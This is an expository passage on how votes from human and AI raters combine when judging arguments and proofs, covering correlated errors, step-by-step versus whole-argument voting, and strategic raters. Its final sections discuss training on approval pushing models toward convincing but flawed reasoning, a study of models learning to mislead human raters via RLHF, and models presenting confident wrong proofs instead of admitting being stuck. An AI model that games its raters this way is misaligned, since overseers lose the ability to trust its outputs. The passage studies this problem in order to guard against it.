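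Suppose the same four raters give open answers, and half of all wrong answers are the most popular wrong answer. The chance that all four give it is 0.026 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.17%. Because the wrong answers are scattered, the risk of a unanimous error is almost the same as it would be for independent raters in a yes-or-no vote.

Scattered wrong answers can help ordinary votes nearly as much. With five such raters, a yes-or-no majority is right 85.8% of the time. If they give open answers and no two wrong answers ever coincide, two correct answers are enough to win, and the vote is right 93.8% of the time. Five independent raters would be right 94.2% of the time in a yes-or-no vote. The explanation therefore works in principle, but it depends on how much wrong answers actually scatter.

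Wrong answers vary less than one might hope. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at maths problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, that answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems, the share was 20% to 63%. When several models failed the same MATH problem, they converged on one wrong answer 53% of the time.

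Kohli's main dataset allows another check, because a mistaken judge could choose either of two wrong labels. If mistaken judges chose between the two at random, all nine would choose the same one about 0.4% of the time. They did so on 29 of the 51 pairs that all nine got wrong (57%), so having two wrong labels often didn't split their votes.

Liu's own measurements also only partly fit this explanation. All four models agreed on a wrong answer on none of the AIME problems and 0.4% of MATH-500, but on 4.0% of olympiad problems, which is more than the 3.0% on GPQA. They did so on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with plausible wrong options. The rate on MATH-500 is low partly because the models are rarely wrong there.

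Liu inspected all six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were grading faults, and in the other four the models shared a convention or an assumption. On one question, for example, every model gave a chemical energy per mole when the answer key used energy per gram.

### Votes on steps and proofs

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out an analysis of each step in a solution before giving a yes-or-no verdict, and tested how well it found the first mistake. Taking the majority of eight verdicts on each step from the same model raised three versions' scores by only 1.3 to 2.2 points, for example from 61.9 to 64.1 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues call this improvement modest compared with the usual gain from voting on maths answers, and suspect that the narrow choice between yes and no is the reason.

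That fits the arithmetic, but it isn't conclusive, because all eight verdicts came from one model. Li and Hai found that repeated one-word verdicts from one model typically had a latent correlation close to 1, which would make the gain small for any kind of answer. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run several different models, using the same ones for both answers and step verdicts.

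*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) tests more directly how reliable unanimous approval of a proof is. An AI checker voted eight times on whether a proof contained an error, and people then checked samples of the results. They found a substantive error in 7.5% of cases where the checker had reported no error in any vote, and in 30.2% of cases where it had reported an error in one vote.

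A single objection therefore matters a lot, but eight approvals are much weaker evidence than they seem. Moving from seven approvals to eight improves the odds that there is no substantive error by a factor of 5.3. If the votes were independent and as reliable on sound proofs as on flawed ones, each approval would multiply the odds by √5.3, or about 2.3. Starting from even odds, eight approvals would give odds of roughly 800 to 1, but the observed odds were about 12 to 1.

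### People who judge arguments

There seems to be no published figure for how strongly people's errors correlate when their judgments of arguments or proofs are checked against an independent expert key. The nearest studies report how much people agree. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people graded AI-written answers to the same 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. In *NaturalProver* (2022), people who evaluated the steps of machine-written proofs reached a kappa of 0.24, which is only fair agreement.

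Agreement alone doesn't reveal shared error. If two raters are each right with probability *p* and have error correlation *r*, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

p² + (1 − p)² + 2r × p(1 − p).

An agreement rate of 66.7% fits graders who are right 80% of the time and whose errors are almost uncorrelated. It also fits graders who are right 60% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.31. In the first case, a majority of eleven graders would be right about 99% of the time. In the second, eleven graders would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

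The usual way of grading proofs makes the missing figure impossible to recover. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded over 40% of the solutions and then discussed their larger disagreements. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions and settled on one grade for each. This is a sensible way to get reliable grades, but it doesn't reveal any gap in a proof that both experts overlook.

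For *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024), graduate students each graded 60 student proofs, and the researchers compared their grades with the instructor's specification. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had measured how accurately people grade such proofs. Besides accuracy, a developer needs to know whether several graders misgraded the same proofs.

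It would not be hard to measure how far raters make the same mistakes. If many of Lightman and colleagues' candidates answered the same screening questions, the existing records would be enough for a rough estimate. A few dozen people could also judge the same set of Li and Hai's maths solutions with planted errors. Until someone does either, Kohli's range of 0.08 to 0.16 is the best available guess for people. It is probably too low for long arguments, where a subtle gap can mislead most readers.

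### What has made errors less alike

Several studies changed something about a panel of AI raters and measured the error correlation before and after.

| Change | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use models from different families instead of sampling one model repeatedly | 0.68 | 0.47 | Liu |
| Use models from different families instead of several from one family | 0.52 | 0.47 | Liu |
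| Add five weaker models to six strong ones | 0.44 | 0.19 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Train the judges further by reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 0.15 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Reword the instructions | 0.39 | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Make the models' sampling more random | 0.39 | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Ask for reasoning before the verdict | 0.39 | 0.46 | Kohli |

Replacing repeated samples from one model with different models helps, but choosing models from different developers adds little more. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. Li and Hai also found no clear effect of family after controlling for the models' capability.

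Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation most, but this is partly because weak models make many mistakes of their own. A rater who tosses a coin has an error correlation of zero with everyone but adds no information. When Hossain and colleagues added the five weaker models to the six strong ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the strong models did not have this lead, and the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

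Asking raters to reason before they judge has had mixed effects on how alike their errors are. In Kohli's panel, it made errors more alike, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Li and Hai found the opposite for eleven open-weight models. When the models checked factual claims step by step, their latent correlation on false claims fell by about 0.19. The fall on maths solutions was smaller and could be due to chance. The strongest models showed no clear change on any task where Li and Hai could make the comparison.

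A developer can also look for evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as the result of running a program. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the average error correlation can fail to reflect the value of such evidence, because the evidence may help mainly on the few items where the vote is close.

If the panel can't be changed, adjusting the number of approvals it requires may still help. Li and Hai set this threshold based on how common flawed items were and how serious each kind of mistake was, then tested it on new items. Compared with a simple majority, errors weighted by seriousness fell by 13% even when they treated the raters as independent, and by 16% when they took the correlations into account.

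## Whether to vote on steps or on the whole argument

Suppose three raters read a three-step argument, and each objects to a different step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | reject | approve | approve | reject |
| Rater B | approve | reject | approve | reject |
| Rater C | approve | approve | reject | reject |
| Majority | approve | approve | approve | reject |

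Every step passes by two votes to one, yet all three raters think the argument fails. A developer will therefore record the argument as sound if they pool verdicts on the steps but as flawed if they pool verdicts on the whole, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) describes this pattern as a case of the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the problem in 1986 for courts with several judges. Most judges may find that the defendant took some action, and most may find that a contract forbade it, while only a minority believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

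List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all voters alike, apply the same rule to every proposition, settle every proposition and always give a consistent result. A developer has to give something up, and there are two usual ways to do so:

- Under the step-by-step procedure, raters vote on each step, and the argument passes if every step wins a majority. What raters think of the argument as a whole doesn't count.
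- Under the whole-argument procedure, each rater gives one verdict on the argument, and the majority of those verdicts decides. The panel gives no verdict on any step.

### A sound argument with ten steps

Suppose all ten steps of an argument are sound, and each rater is right about each step with probability 0.8, independently of the other steps and the other raters. A rater then approves all ten steps with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%. Nearly nine raters in ten reject the argument, so a majority vote on the whole argument almost always goes against it.

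If eleven such raters vote step by step, their majority is right about any one step 98.8% of the time. It approves all ten steps about 89% of the time.

Now suppose one of the ten steps is flawed. If the panel votes step by step, it must miss that flaw and pass the other nine steps to wrongly approve the argument, which happens about 1% of the time. A single rater judging the whole argument wrongly approves it with probability 0.2 × 0.8^9, or 2.7%, so a majority of eleven hardly ever approves it.

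| Eleven raters | Step-by-step | Whole argument |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a sound argument | 89% | 0.04% |
| Approve an argument with one flawed step | 1% | almost never |

The whole-argument panel catches every flaw only because it rejects nearly every argument. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), List compares this to a medical test that gives the same result whether or not the patient is ill.

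The developer could require fewer approvals, since a rater approves sound arguments four times as often as flawed ones. If one approval out of eleven is enough, the panel approves 71% of sound arguments and 26% of flawed ones. This is an improvement, but it is still far worse than voting on steps, because a verdict on the whole argument doesn't show which steps the rater doubted.

For a sound argument with *k* steps, a majority vote on the whole works only if *p*^k exceeds 1/2, where *p* is a rater's competence on each step. This requires a competence above 0.71 for two steps, 0.79 for three, 0.93 for ten and 0.986 for fifty. Voting on steps is therefore better for long arguments, at least while raters' errors on different steps are independent.

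### Right verdicts and right reasons

A panel can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a flawed argument because of a step that was fine. To be right for the right reasons, it must judge every step correctly. Under the whole-argument procedure, this means a majority of the raters must each judge every step correctly.

By this standard, voting on steps is never worse than voting on the whole argument. If the same majority of raters is right about every step, a majority is right about each step. The converse is false, because different raters can make up the majority on different steps.

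List worked out what happens in very large panels when an argument has two steps.

| Competence on each step | The argument | Step-by-step | Whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 0.71 | Both steps sound | Right, for the right reasons | Wrong |
| Between 0.5 and 0.71 | At least one flaw | Right, for the right reasons | Right, but not for the right reasons |
| Above 0.71 | Any | Right, for the right reasons | Right, for the right reasons |

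If only the verdict matters, the ranking of the two procedures can change in smaller panels. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares how well the procedures track the truth, and a shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, sets out the model. Voting on the whole argument tends to do better when there are few raters, when they are not very competent and when steps are often flawed.

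The next table applies their formulas to a two-step argument. Each step is sound with probability 0.5, and each rater judges a step correctly with probability 0.6.

| | Step-by-step | Whole argument |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, right verdict | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 3 raters, right for the right reasons | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| 11 raters, right verdict | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| 11 raters, right for the right reasons | 56.8% | 16.6% |

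With three raters, voting on the whole argument is slightly more accurate than voting on steps. It does better because it rejects more arguments, and three-quarters of these arguments contain a flaw. A developer who rejected all of them would be right 75% of the time, more often than with either procedure.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, remove this effect by counting the rates of wrong approval and wrong rejection separately. They prove that if both rates matter equally and raters err independently, the step-by-step procedure is best for every panel size and every competence above 1/2. With three raters at 0.6, it wrongly rejects 58% of sound two-step arguments and wrongly approves 23% of those with one flaw, for a total of 81 points. Voting on the whole argument gives 70% and 15%, for a total of 85.

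If wrong approvals are much worse than wrong rejections, the stricter whole-argument procedure can be the better choice. Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise for two-step arguments. The argument passes if the raters who approve both steps outnumber those who reject the first step and outnumber those who reject the second. Suppose three of seven raters approve both steps, two reject only the first and two reject only the second. The argument fails a vote on the whole by 4–3 but passes under the compromise, because the three who approve both steps outnumber the two who reject each step.

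Being right for the right reasons matters more to a developer than to most committees, because the developer may use the step labels to train a process reward model. If voters correctly reject an argument but mark the wrong step as the error, the labels train the model to penalise sound reasoning.

### One fault that raters put in different places

So far we have assumed that raters doubt a whole argument only because they doubt individual steps. But people are sometimes better at noticing that something is wrong than at saying where. List imagines experts who must decide whether a space shuttle is safe. If a component is faulty, each expert will probably sense danger, but they will suspect different components. No component gets a majority against it, so a committee that votes on components declares the shuttle safe.

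The same could happen with a long proof that reaches an implausible result. Suppose the proof has one flaw, and each rater realises with probability 0.7 that something is wrong. A rater blames the flawed step with probability 0.3 and some other step with probability 0.4. Eleven raters voting on the whole proof reject it 92% of the time. If they vote on steps instead, they reject it only about 8% of the time, and a larger panel rejects it even less often.

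The three objections in the opening table could therefore be three false alarms, or three raters could have noticed the same fault. The votes alone don't show which, but the raters' record on sound arguments helps. If they reject most sound arguments of that length, three rejections are weak evidence of a fault. The evidence is strong if they approve nine in ten, even though no two raters agree on the step. List's general advice is to find out whether voters are right more often than not on the premises or on the conclusion, and to vote on that.

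A developer can ask the same raters to vote on each step and on the whole argument. If most raters approve each step but most reject the whole, they should review the argument again after seeing each other's objections.

### Assumptions behind voting on steps

The ten-step calculation assumes that a rater's errors on different steps are independent. In practice, a rater who is careful on step 2 is probably careful on step 7. If half the raters have a competence of 0.95 and half 0.65, the average is still 0.8, but 31% of raters approve a sound ten-step argument instead of 10.7%. That is still short of a majority, so a vote on the whole argument still fails. List points out that the two procedures always agree in the extreme case where a rater who is right about one step is right about all of them.

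Competence also has to be above 1/2 on every step, and a high average doesn't guarantee that. Suppose nine of the ten steps are routine, with competence 0.99, and one is hard, with competence 0.4. The average is 0.93, but if the flaw is in the hard step, eleven raters voting on steps catch it only 25% of the time. A vote on the whole argument rejects it 37% of the time, partly because raters see flaws in sound steps. Adding raters lowers both figures. Flaws probably are concentrated in hard steps, because a model that makes few mistakes on routine steps makes most of its mistakes on hard ones.

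Another assumption is that an argument has one natural division into steps. Suppose the developer merges the ten steps into five pairs, and each rater approves a pair only if they approve both halves. Each rater then has a 0.64 chance of approving a sound pair, and majority votes of eleven raters approve all five pairs only 40% of the time, down from 89% for the ten separate steps. With two blocks of five steps, the figure is about 1%. These differences come entirely from where the developer split the text.

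Bovens and Rabinowicz found that dividing an argument more finely can also have the opposite effect, making a panel reject a step it would otherwise accept. Suppose a step needs either fact A or fact B. Two of five raters accept only A, two accept only B and one accepts neither. If the panel votes on each fact separately, it rejects both by 3–2 and so rejects the step, even though it would accept "A or B" by 4–1 as a single claim. The result of a vote on the whole argument doesn't depend on how the argument is divided.

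Raters must also be able to judge each step in context, because some faults are visible only to someone who has the whole argument in mind. A proof might cover positive and negative numbers correctly but never mention zero. A policy analysis might use "small firm" to mean fewer than 50 employees in step 2 and fewer than 250 in step 8, with each step true under its own definition. Such a fault is technically in one step, the one that draws the general conclusion or joins the two claims, but a rater who sees only that step, or skims the earlier ones, has little chance of finding it.

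As a partial remedy, raters could also vote on whether the steps together cover every case and use each term in the same sense throughout. This keeps the benefit of voting on steps and lets raters flag faults in the argument as a whole. But it only works if raters are right about this question more often than not, and it is likely to be the hardest one they vote on.

### What strategic raters do

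Everything above assumes that raters vote honestly. De Clippel and Eliaz (2015), in *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, studied raters who all want the right verdict but vote strategically to get it. They found that for a panel of any finite size, voting on premises is at least as good as voting on the outcome, and sometimes better.

An earlier version of the paper contains a short proof that the step vote can achieve whatever the vote on the whole argument can. Raters can copy any Nash equilibrium of the whole-argument vote in the step vote. A rater who would have voted yes approves every step, and one who would have voted no submits one fixed set of verdicts that fails the argument. The results are identical, and de Clippel and Eliaz show that nobody gains by deviating. The proof covers any majority or supermajority rule short of unanimity, and any logical link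 between the premises and the decision.

They also show that the advantage almost always becomes negligible in large panels, because strategic raters who vote on the whole argument nearly always get close to the best possible decision. In the ten-step example, a large honest panel rejects every sound argument, but strategic raters correct for their own strictness. A rater's vote changes the result only if the other ten split evenly. Honest raters approve so rarely that an even split is over 600 times as likely with a sound argument as with a flawed one. A rater who sees this will approve despite having a doubt or two. This has the same effect as lowering the bar, but the developer doesn't have to do anything.

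In practice, raters are unlikely to know enough to do this. The copied equilibrium would also make the step labels useless for training, even though the verdict on the argument might be right, because raters in it approve or reject steps regardless of what they think of each step.

Voting on steps can also give raters a reason to lie if each wants their own verdict to win. In the opening table, rater A thinks the argument fails but sees that it is about to pass. A can stop it from passing by falsely rejecting step 2, which B already rejects. List explains that a vote on the whole argument gives such raters no reason to lie. If all of them vote strategically on steps, they reject every step of any argument they think is flawed, and the two procedures give the same result. Paid raters who never see the other votes have little opportunity to vote strategically, but raters who care about an argument's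 conclusion might reject extra steps as a precaution.

### How developers combine step verdicts

The most direct use of the step-by-step procedure is to pool verdicts on each part and judge the whole by its worst part. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* for AI answers based on supplied documents. Annotators judged whether the documents supported each sentence, contradicted it or didn't mention its content. Each sentence received the majority label, and the worst of these labels determined whether the whole answer counted as faithful to the documents.

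Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two annotators who were each right 77% of the time and made independent errors would be right about 92% of the time when they agreed, so the gain from a second annotator was close to what we would expect under independence. Chen and colleagues began with two annotators and added up to four more if they disagreed. For the later part of the data, they used three per sentence, after using Dawid and Skene's method to remove weak annotators.

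The strictest-label rule needs very accurate sentence labels. If each label were right 89% of the time and errors were independent, an answer with five faithful sentences would be labeled faithful only 56% of the time. Extra annotators on disputed sentences help prevent this. The task was also easier to divide than reasoning, because a reader can compare one sentence with a document without following a chain of inference.

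Asking raters for the first error can work like a vote on the whole argument, even though each rater marks a single step. If a developer applies Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule to the opening table and then takes a majority vote on each step, A's mark counts against all three steps, B's against steps 2 and 3, and C's against step 3 only.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to reject, separate verdicts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
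| Votes to reject, first-error marks | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The argument passes with separate verdicts but fails at step 2 with first-error marks. With first-error marks, the last step wins a majority only if most raters find no error anywhere, which is also the condition for passing a vote on the whole argument. For the sound ten-step argument, 51% of raters find no error in the first three steps, and 41% find none in the first four, so a large panel would wrongly report an error at step 4. A developer who pools such marks should count only the steps up to each rater's mark and leave the later ones unlabelled.

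A developer can drop the step labels that look unreliable instead of forcing a verdict on every step. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DC-W2S* on biological reasoning questions, such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. They had 351,000 model-written solutions and no expert labels. An AI judge labelled each step under three prompts, and other models tried to finish the solution from that step. Each step's final label was the majority verdict across the judge's labels and the results of these attempts.

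Chan and colleagues then sorted the labels by two measures of consensus. One is agreement on the step itself, calculated as 1 minus the variance of the verdicts, which gives 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.75 for an even split. The other is the average agreement on the 20 most similar steps elsewhere in the data. Dividing each measure into high and low gives four classes of label.

They trained process reward models on different selections of labels and used each model to pick the best of eight solutions. Training on majority labels gave an average F1 score of 68.5 across four types of cell, against 66.9 with labels from a single source. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Filtering gave more mixed results. The table compares the full set with 100,000 solutions chosen to balance the four classes. Where two filtered scores appear, they come from two ways of measuring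 how similar genes are.

| Test | All 351,000 solutions | Selected 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New cell type, solutions from a general model | 64.0 | about 64.5 |
| New cell type, solutions from a biology model | 70.6 | 68.4 and 69.7 |
| New task about genetic variants | 87.4 | 88.9 and 89.1 |

Filtering clearly saves data and may help when the task changes, but it doesn't reliably give a better reward model. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues kept only the labels with high consensus on both measures, about 62% of the total, and lost almost no performance. Labels with low agreement on the step but high agreement on similar steps did poorly alone. But adding them to the high-consensus labels improved results on the new cell type, so some disputed steps evidently carry useful information.

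These scores measure the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show whether the surviving labels were correct. The AI judge had seen the right answer, and the other models' attempts tested only whether a step was useful. The labellers also came from one family of models, so they are likely to make the same errors. Such a filter removes steps on which the labellers disagree, but if they all accept a persuasive flawed step, it keeps the step and ranks its label among the most reliable.

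## Whether approval survives persuasive but flawed reasoning

Splitting an argument into steps doesn't help if most raters approve the flawed step. A panel of any size tends to fail on misleading items, so its value depends on how often such items come up. Training an AI model to win approval may make persuasive flaws more common in its reasoning.

### Errors that most people share

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, people may accept the argument that all mammals breathe air and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals. All three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two. The same reasoning would make crows mammals, since they breathe air too. In experiments from 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises, and varied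 both the logic and the believability of the conclusions.

| Share of people who accepted the argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

People correctly reject invalid arguments with believable conclusions only 29% of the time. If eleven people each had that chance and voted independently, a majority would reject such an argument about 7% of the time. The average person's overall accuracy is still 66%, above the 50% Condorcet's theorem requires, if valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions are all equally common. People also misjudge good arguments, and 44% rejected valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They might reject a sound argument for a surprising result for the same reason.

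Money and experience don't necessarily correct a shared error. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had American football fans wager more than $20,000 over a season. The fans bet against a point spread, the margin by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay off. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, but the fans still picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage. The bias grew over the season, perhaps because of how the fans explained their wins and losses to themselves.

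When people instead estimated the point difference between the teams, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans evidently had useful knowledge that they didn't apply when answering the betting question. Raters might also do better if a developer asked them what justifies each step instead of whether the argument is correct.

There is also evidence that people can recognise a good argument they failed to find themselves. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people reasoning problems, then showed them an argument against their answer. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. Confident people were as likely to change their minds as hesitant ones. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. The problems were short and their answers easy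 to demonstrate, though, and a gap in a long proof may be harder to explain.

### How well experts judge AI-written proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They found 43% of the proofs correct. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues infer from this that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time, but they assume that judges err independently.

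If the judges' errors are correlated, the same agreement rate is consistent with a higher error rate, 7% at a correlation of 0.3 and 11% at 0.5. Most of the disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not fix. Two judges very likely overlooked the same error at times.

Experts sometimes agree less when they use finer grades or judge more advanced mathematics. In *GTBench* (2026), for instance, two experts agreed only moderately when they judged AI answers to problems in graph theory, the study of networks.

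| Study | What experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Competition proofs, correct or not | 90.4% |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* | Olympiad proofs with planted errors, 0 to 7 points | 58% exact, 85% within a point |
| *IMProofBench* | Research-level answers, overall progress from 0 to 3 | about 90% |
| *GTBench* | Graph theory answers, under two prompts | Cohen's kappa of 0.57 and 0.52 |

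The experts who graded the proofs with planted errors still agreed with each other more closely than any AI grader agreed with the expert grades. But planted errors may be a poor guide to real ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, warns that inserting errors can produce mistakes that wouldn't arise in practice. It adds that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental problem that takes an expert a long time to find.

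In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI solutions to unpublished research problems, with two or three referees for each. The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who checked a few steps at random would mostly see the good ones.

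The referees caught these faults and passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, so expert approval of AI-written proofs is useful. But these experts were specialists who had time to referee in person, and most raters lack both the training and the time.

### How selection and training change what approval means

A jury theorem describes how often a panel is right on a fixed mix of items, but a developer who selects items by the panel's approval, or trains on that approval, changes the mix.

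Suppose that on a hard problem, 1% of a model's attempts are sound, 4% are flawed but convincing, and 95% are plainly bad. A panel approves the sound attempts and the convincing flawed ones, and rejects the rest. It judges 96% of attempts correctly, but four-fifths of the 5% it approves are flawed.

If the model can keep trying until the panel approves an argument, the developer gets an approved argument 40% of the time with up to ten attempts and 99% of the time with up to a hundred. The chance of ending up with an approved but flawed argument rises from 4% with one attempt to 32% with ten and 80% with a hundred, even though neither the model nor the raters have got worse.

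Adding raters helps only if fewer than half of them approve persuasive but flawed attempts. Suppose each rater approves a sound attempt with probability 0.9 and never approves a plainly bad one. The table shows the share of majority-approved attempts that are flawed.

| Raters | Each convincing flaw misleads 60% of raters | Each misleads 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% |
| 101 | 80% | 8% |

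In the middle column, sound attempts get 90% of the votes and flawed ones only 60%, so a developer could still make the large panel reliable by requiring 75% approval. With 101 raters, fewer than 1% of the approved attempts would then be flawed. But this works only if no flaw is as convincing as a sound argument. If a tenth of the convincing flawed attempts get 90% of the votes, about 29% of the attempts approved at the 75% threshold are flawed.

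Training raises the same issue. Developers usually reward approval but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the usual penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. The next table uses β = 0.1 and the same starting mix, with a very large panel. In the two middle columns, convincing flaws win 60% of votes. In the last one, they win 95%.

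| Attempts | Before training | Reward is the majority verdict | Reward is the share who approve | The same, but flaws win 95% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1% | 20% | 83% | 13% |
| Convincing but flawed | 4% | 80% | 16% | 87% |
| Plainly bad | 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |

Training on majority verdicts makes the model reason soundly twenty times as often, but it cuts the panel's accuracy from 96% to 20% because it removes nearly all the attempts the panel could judge correctly. A developer who still relied on the 96% figure would be badly misled. Training on the share of raters who approve works much better, since it preserves the difference between 90% and 60% approval. That advantage disappears once some flawed arguments convince more raters than a sound argument does, because training favours whatever wins the most approval and will favour those flawed arguments if the model can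 produce them.

Evidence from real proof selection is more encouraging than the example. Dekoninck and colleagues had an AI judge choose among several proofs of the same problem, then had people grade the chosen ones. Ordinary selection methods raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and a method that compared proofs with each other raised it to 47%. The judge favoured sound proofs in that mix, but even with the best method, more than half of the chosen proofs were wrong.

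Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, applied much stronger selection. Their system wrote 384 attempts at each problem, then revised the best ones for up to seven more rounds. It accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from two AI models were favourable. At the 2026 Olympiad, official graders gave its submissions full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. On the two problems it failed to solve, the system's own scores implied a total of about four points, slightly more than the two points the graders gave. A separate panel of AI models overrated those submissions by about the same amount, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a shared blind spot.

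### Experiments on training with human approval

The best-known experiment on this question is now mostly of historical interest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models using rewards meant to imitate human approval. The two tasks were answering questions about a long passage and writing short programs. People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

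In all three versions of the experiment, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. People also approved wrong outputs more often.

| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, model of verdicts on such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
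| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the passage questions, wrong answers went from misleading a minority of people to misleading a large majority. With most people misled, adding raters would have made the verdicts worse.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the passage questions were never given the passage. The model in training was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that text. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour answers that sounded right.

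They repeated the version with general preferences, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld part of the passage again and kept the other changes, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the smaller changes must therefore account for part of the difference.

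This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training has the effect Wen and colleagues measured. However, Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and left out the human part, so they can't say how often people would have approved the new model's wrong answers. Wen and colleagues maintain that limited information is realistic, because people short of time can't check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

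The two results fit together well. Training on approval can teach a model to be right if approval depends on being right and the model can find right answers. If the judge can't see the evidence, a sound answer gets no more approval than a convincing wrong one. Raters of a proof can usually read the whole text, but a rater who can't follow the hardest step is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the passage.

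### Fresh labels and expert raters

A reward model fitted to a model's early outputs may be unreliable on its later ones. Developers can respond by collecting new verdicts on the model's current outputs and refitting the reward model. This corrects the reward model where it no longer matches the raters' verdicts, but it doesn't correct the raters' own mistakes, so they will still approve flawed reasoning if it persuades them.

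Fresh labels are more useful if a developer also has better judges check a sample of what the panel approves. In the example of a model trained on majority verdicts, judges who made no mistakes would find about 40 flawed arguments in a sample of 50 approved ones, or 80%, with a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. A small audit is enough to reveal a problem this large, but it has to sample current output, because the panel's record on the original mix would still be 96%.

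Even expert review alone may not filter out enough of the flawed arguments that a panel has approved. Suppose one in five attempts is sound, and an expert misjudges 5% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. Then 17% of the attempts the expert passes are flawed. That share rises to about a third if the expert's error rate is 11%, which is the rate that fits Dekoninck and colleagues' data if judges' errors are strongly correlated. The true figures could be worse, because these error rates are averages that include plainly bad proofs, while the flawed arguments the expert would review have already fooled one panel.

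A developer can also discourage a model from bluffing. *IMProofBench* reports that models almost never admit to being stuck and tend to present a convincing but incorrect proof instead. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a scoring system that discourages this, used in the third batch of First Proof in October 2026. Wrong solutions could score below zero, while blank solutions and those acknowledged as partial scored zero for correctness.

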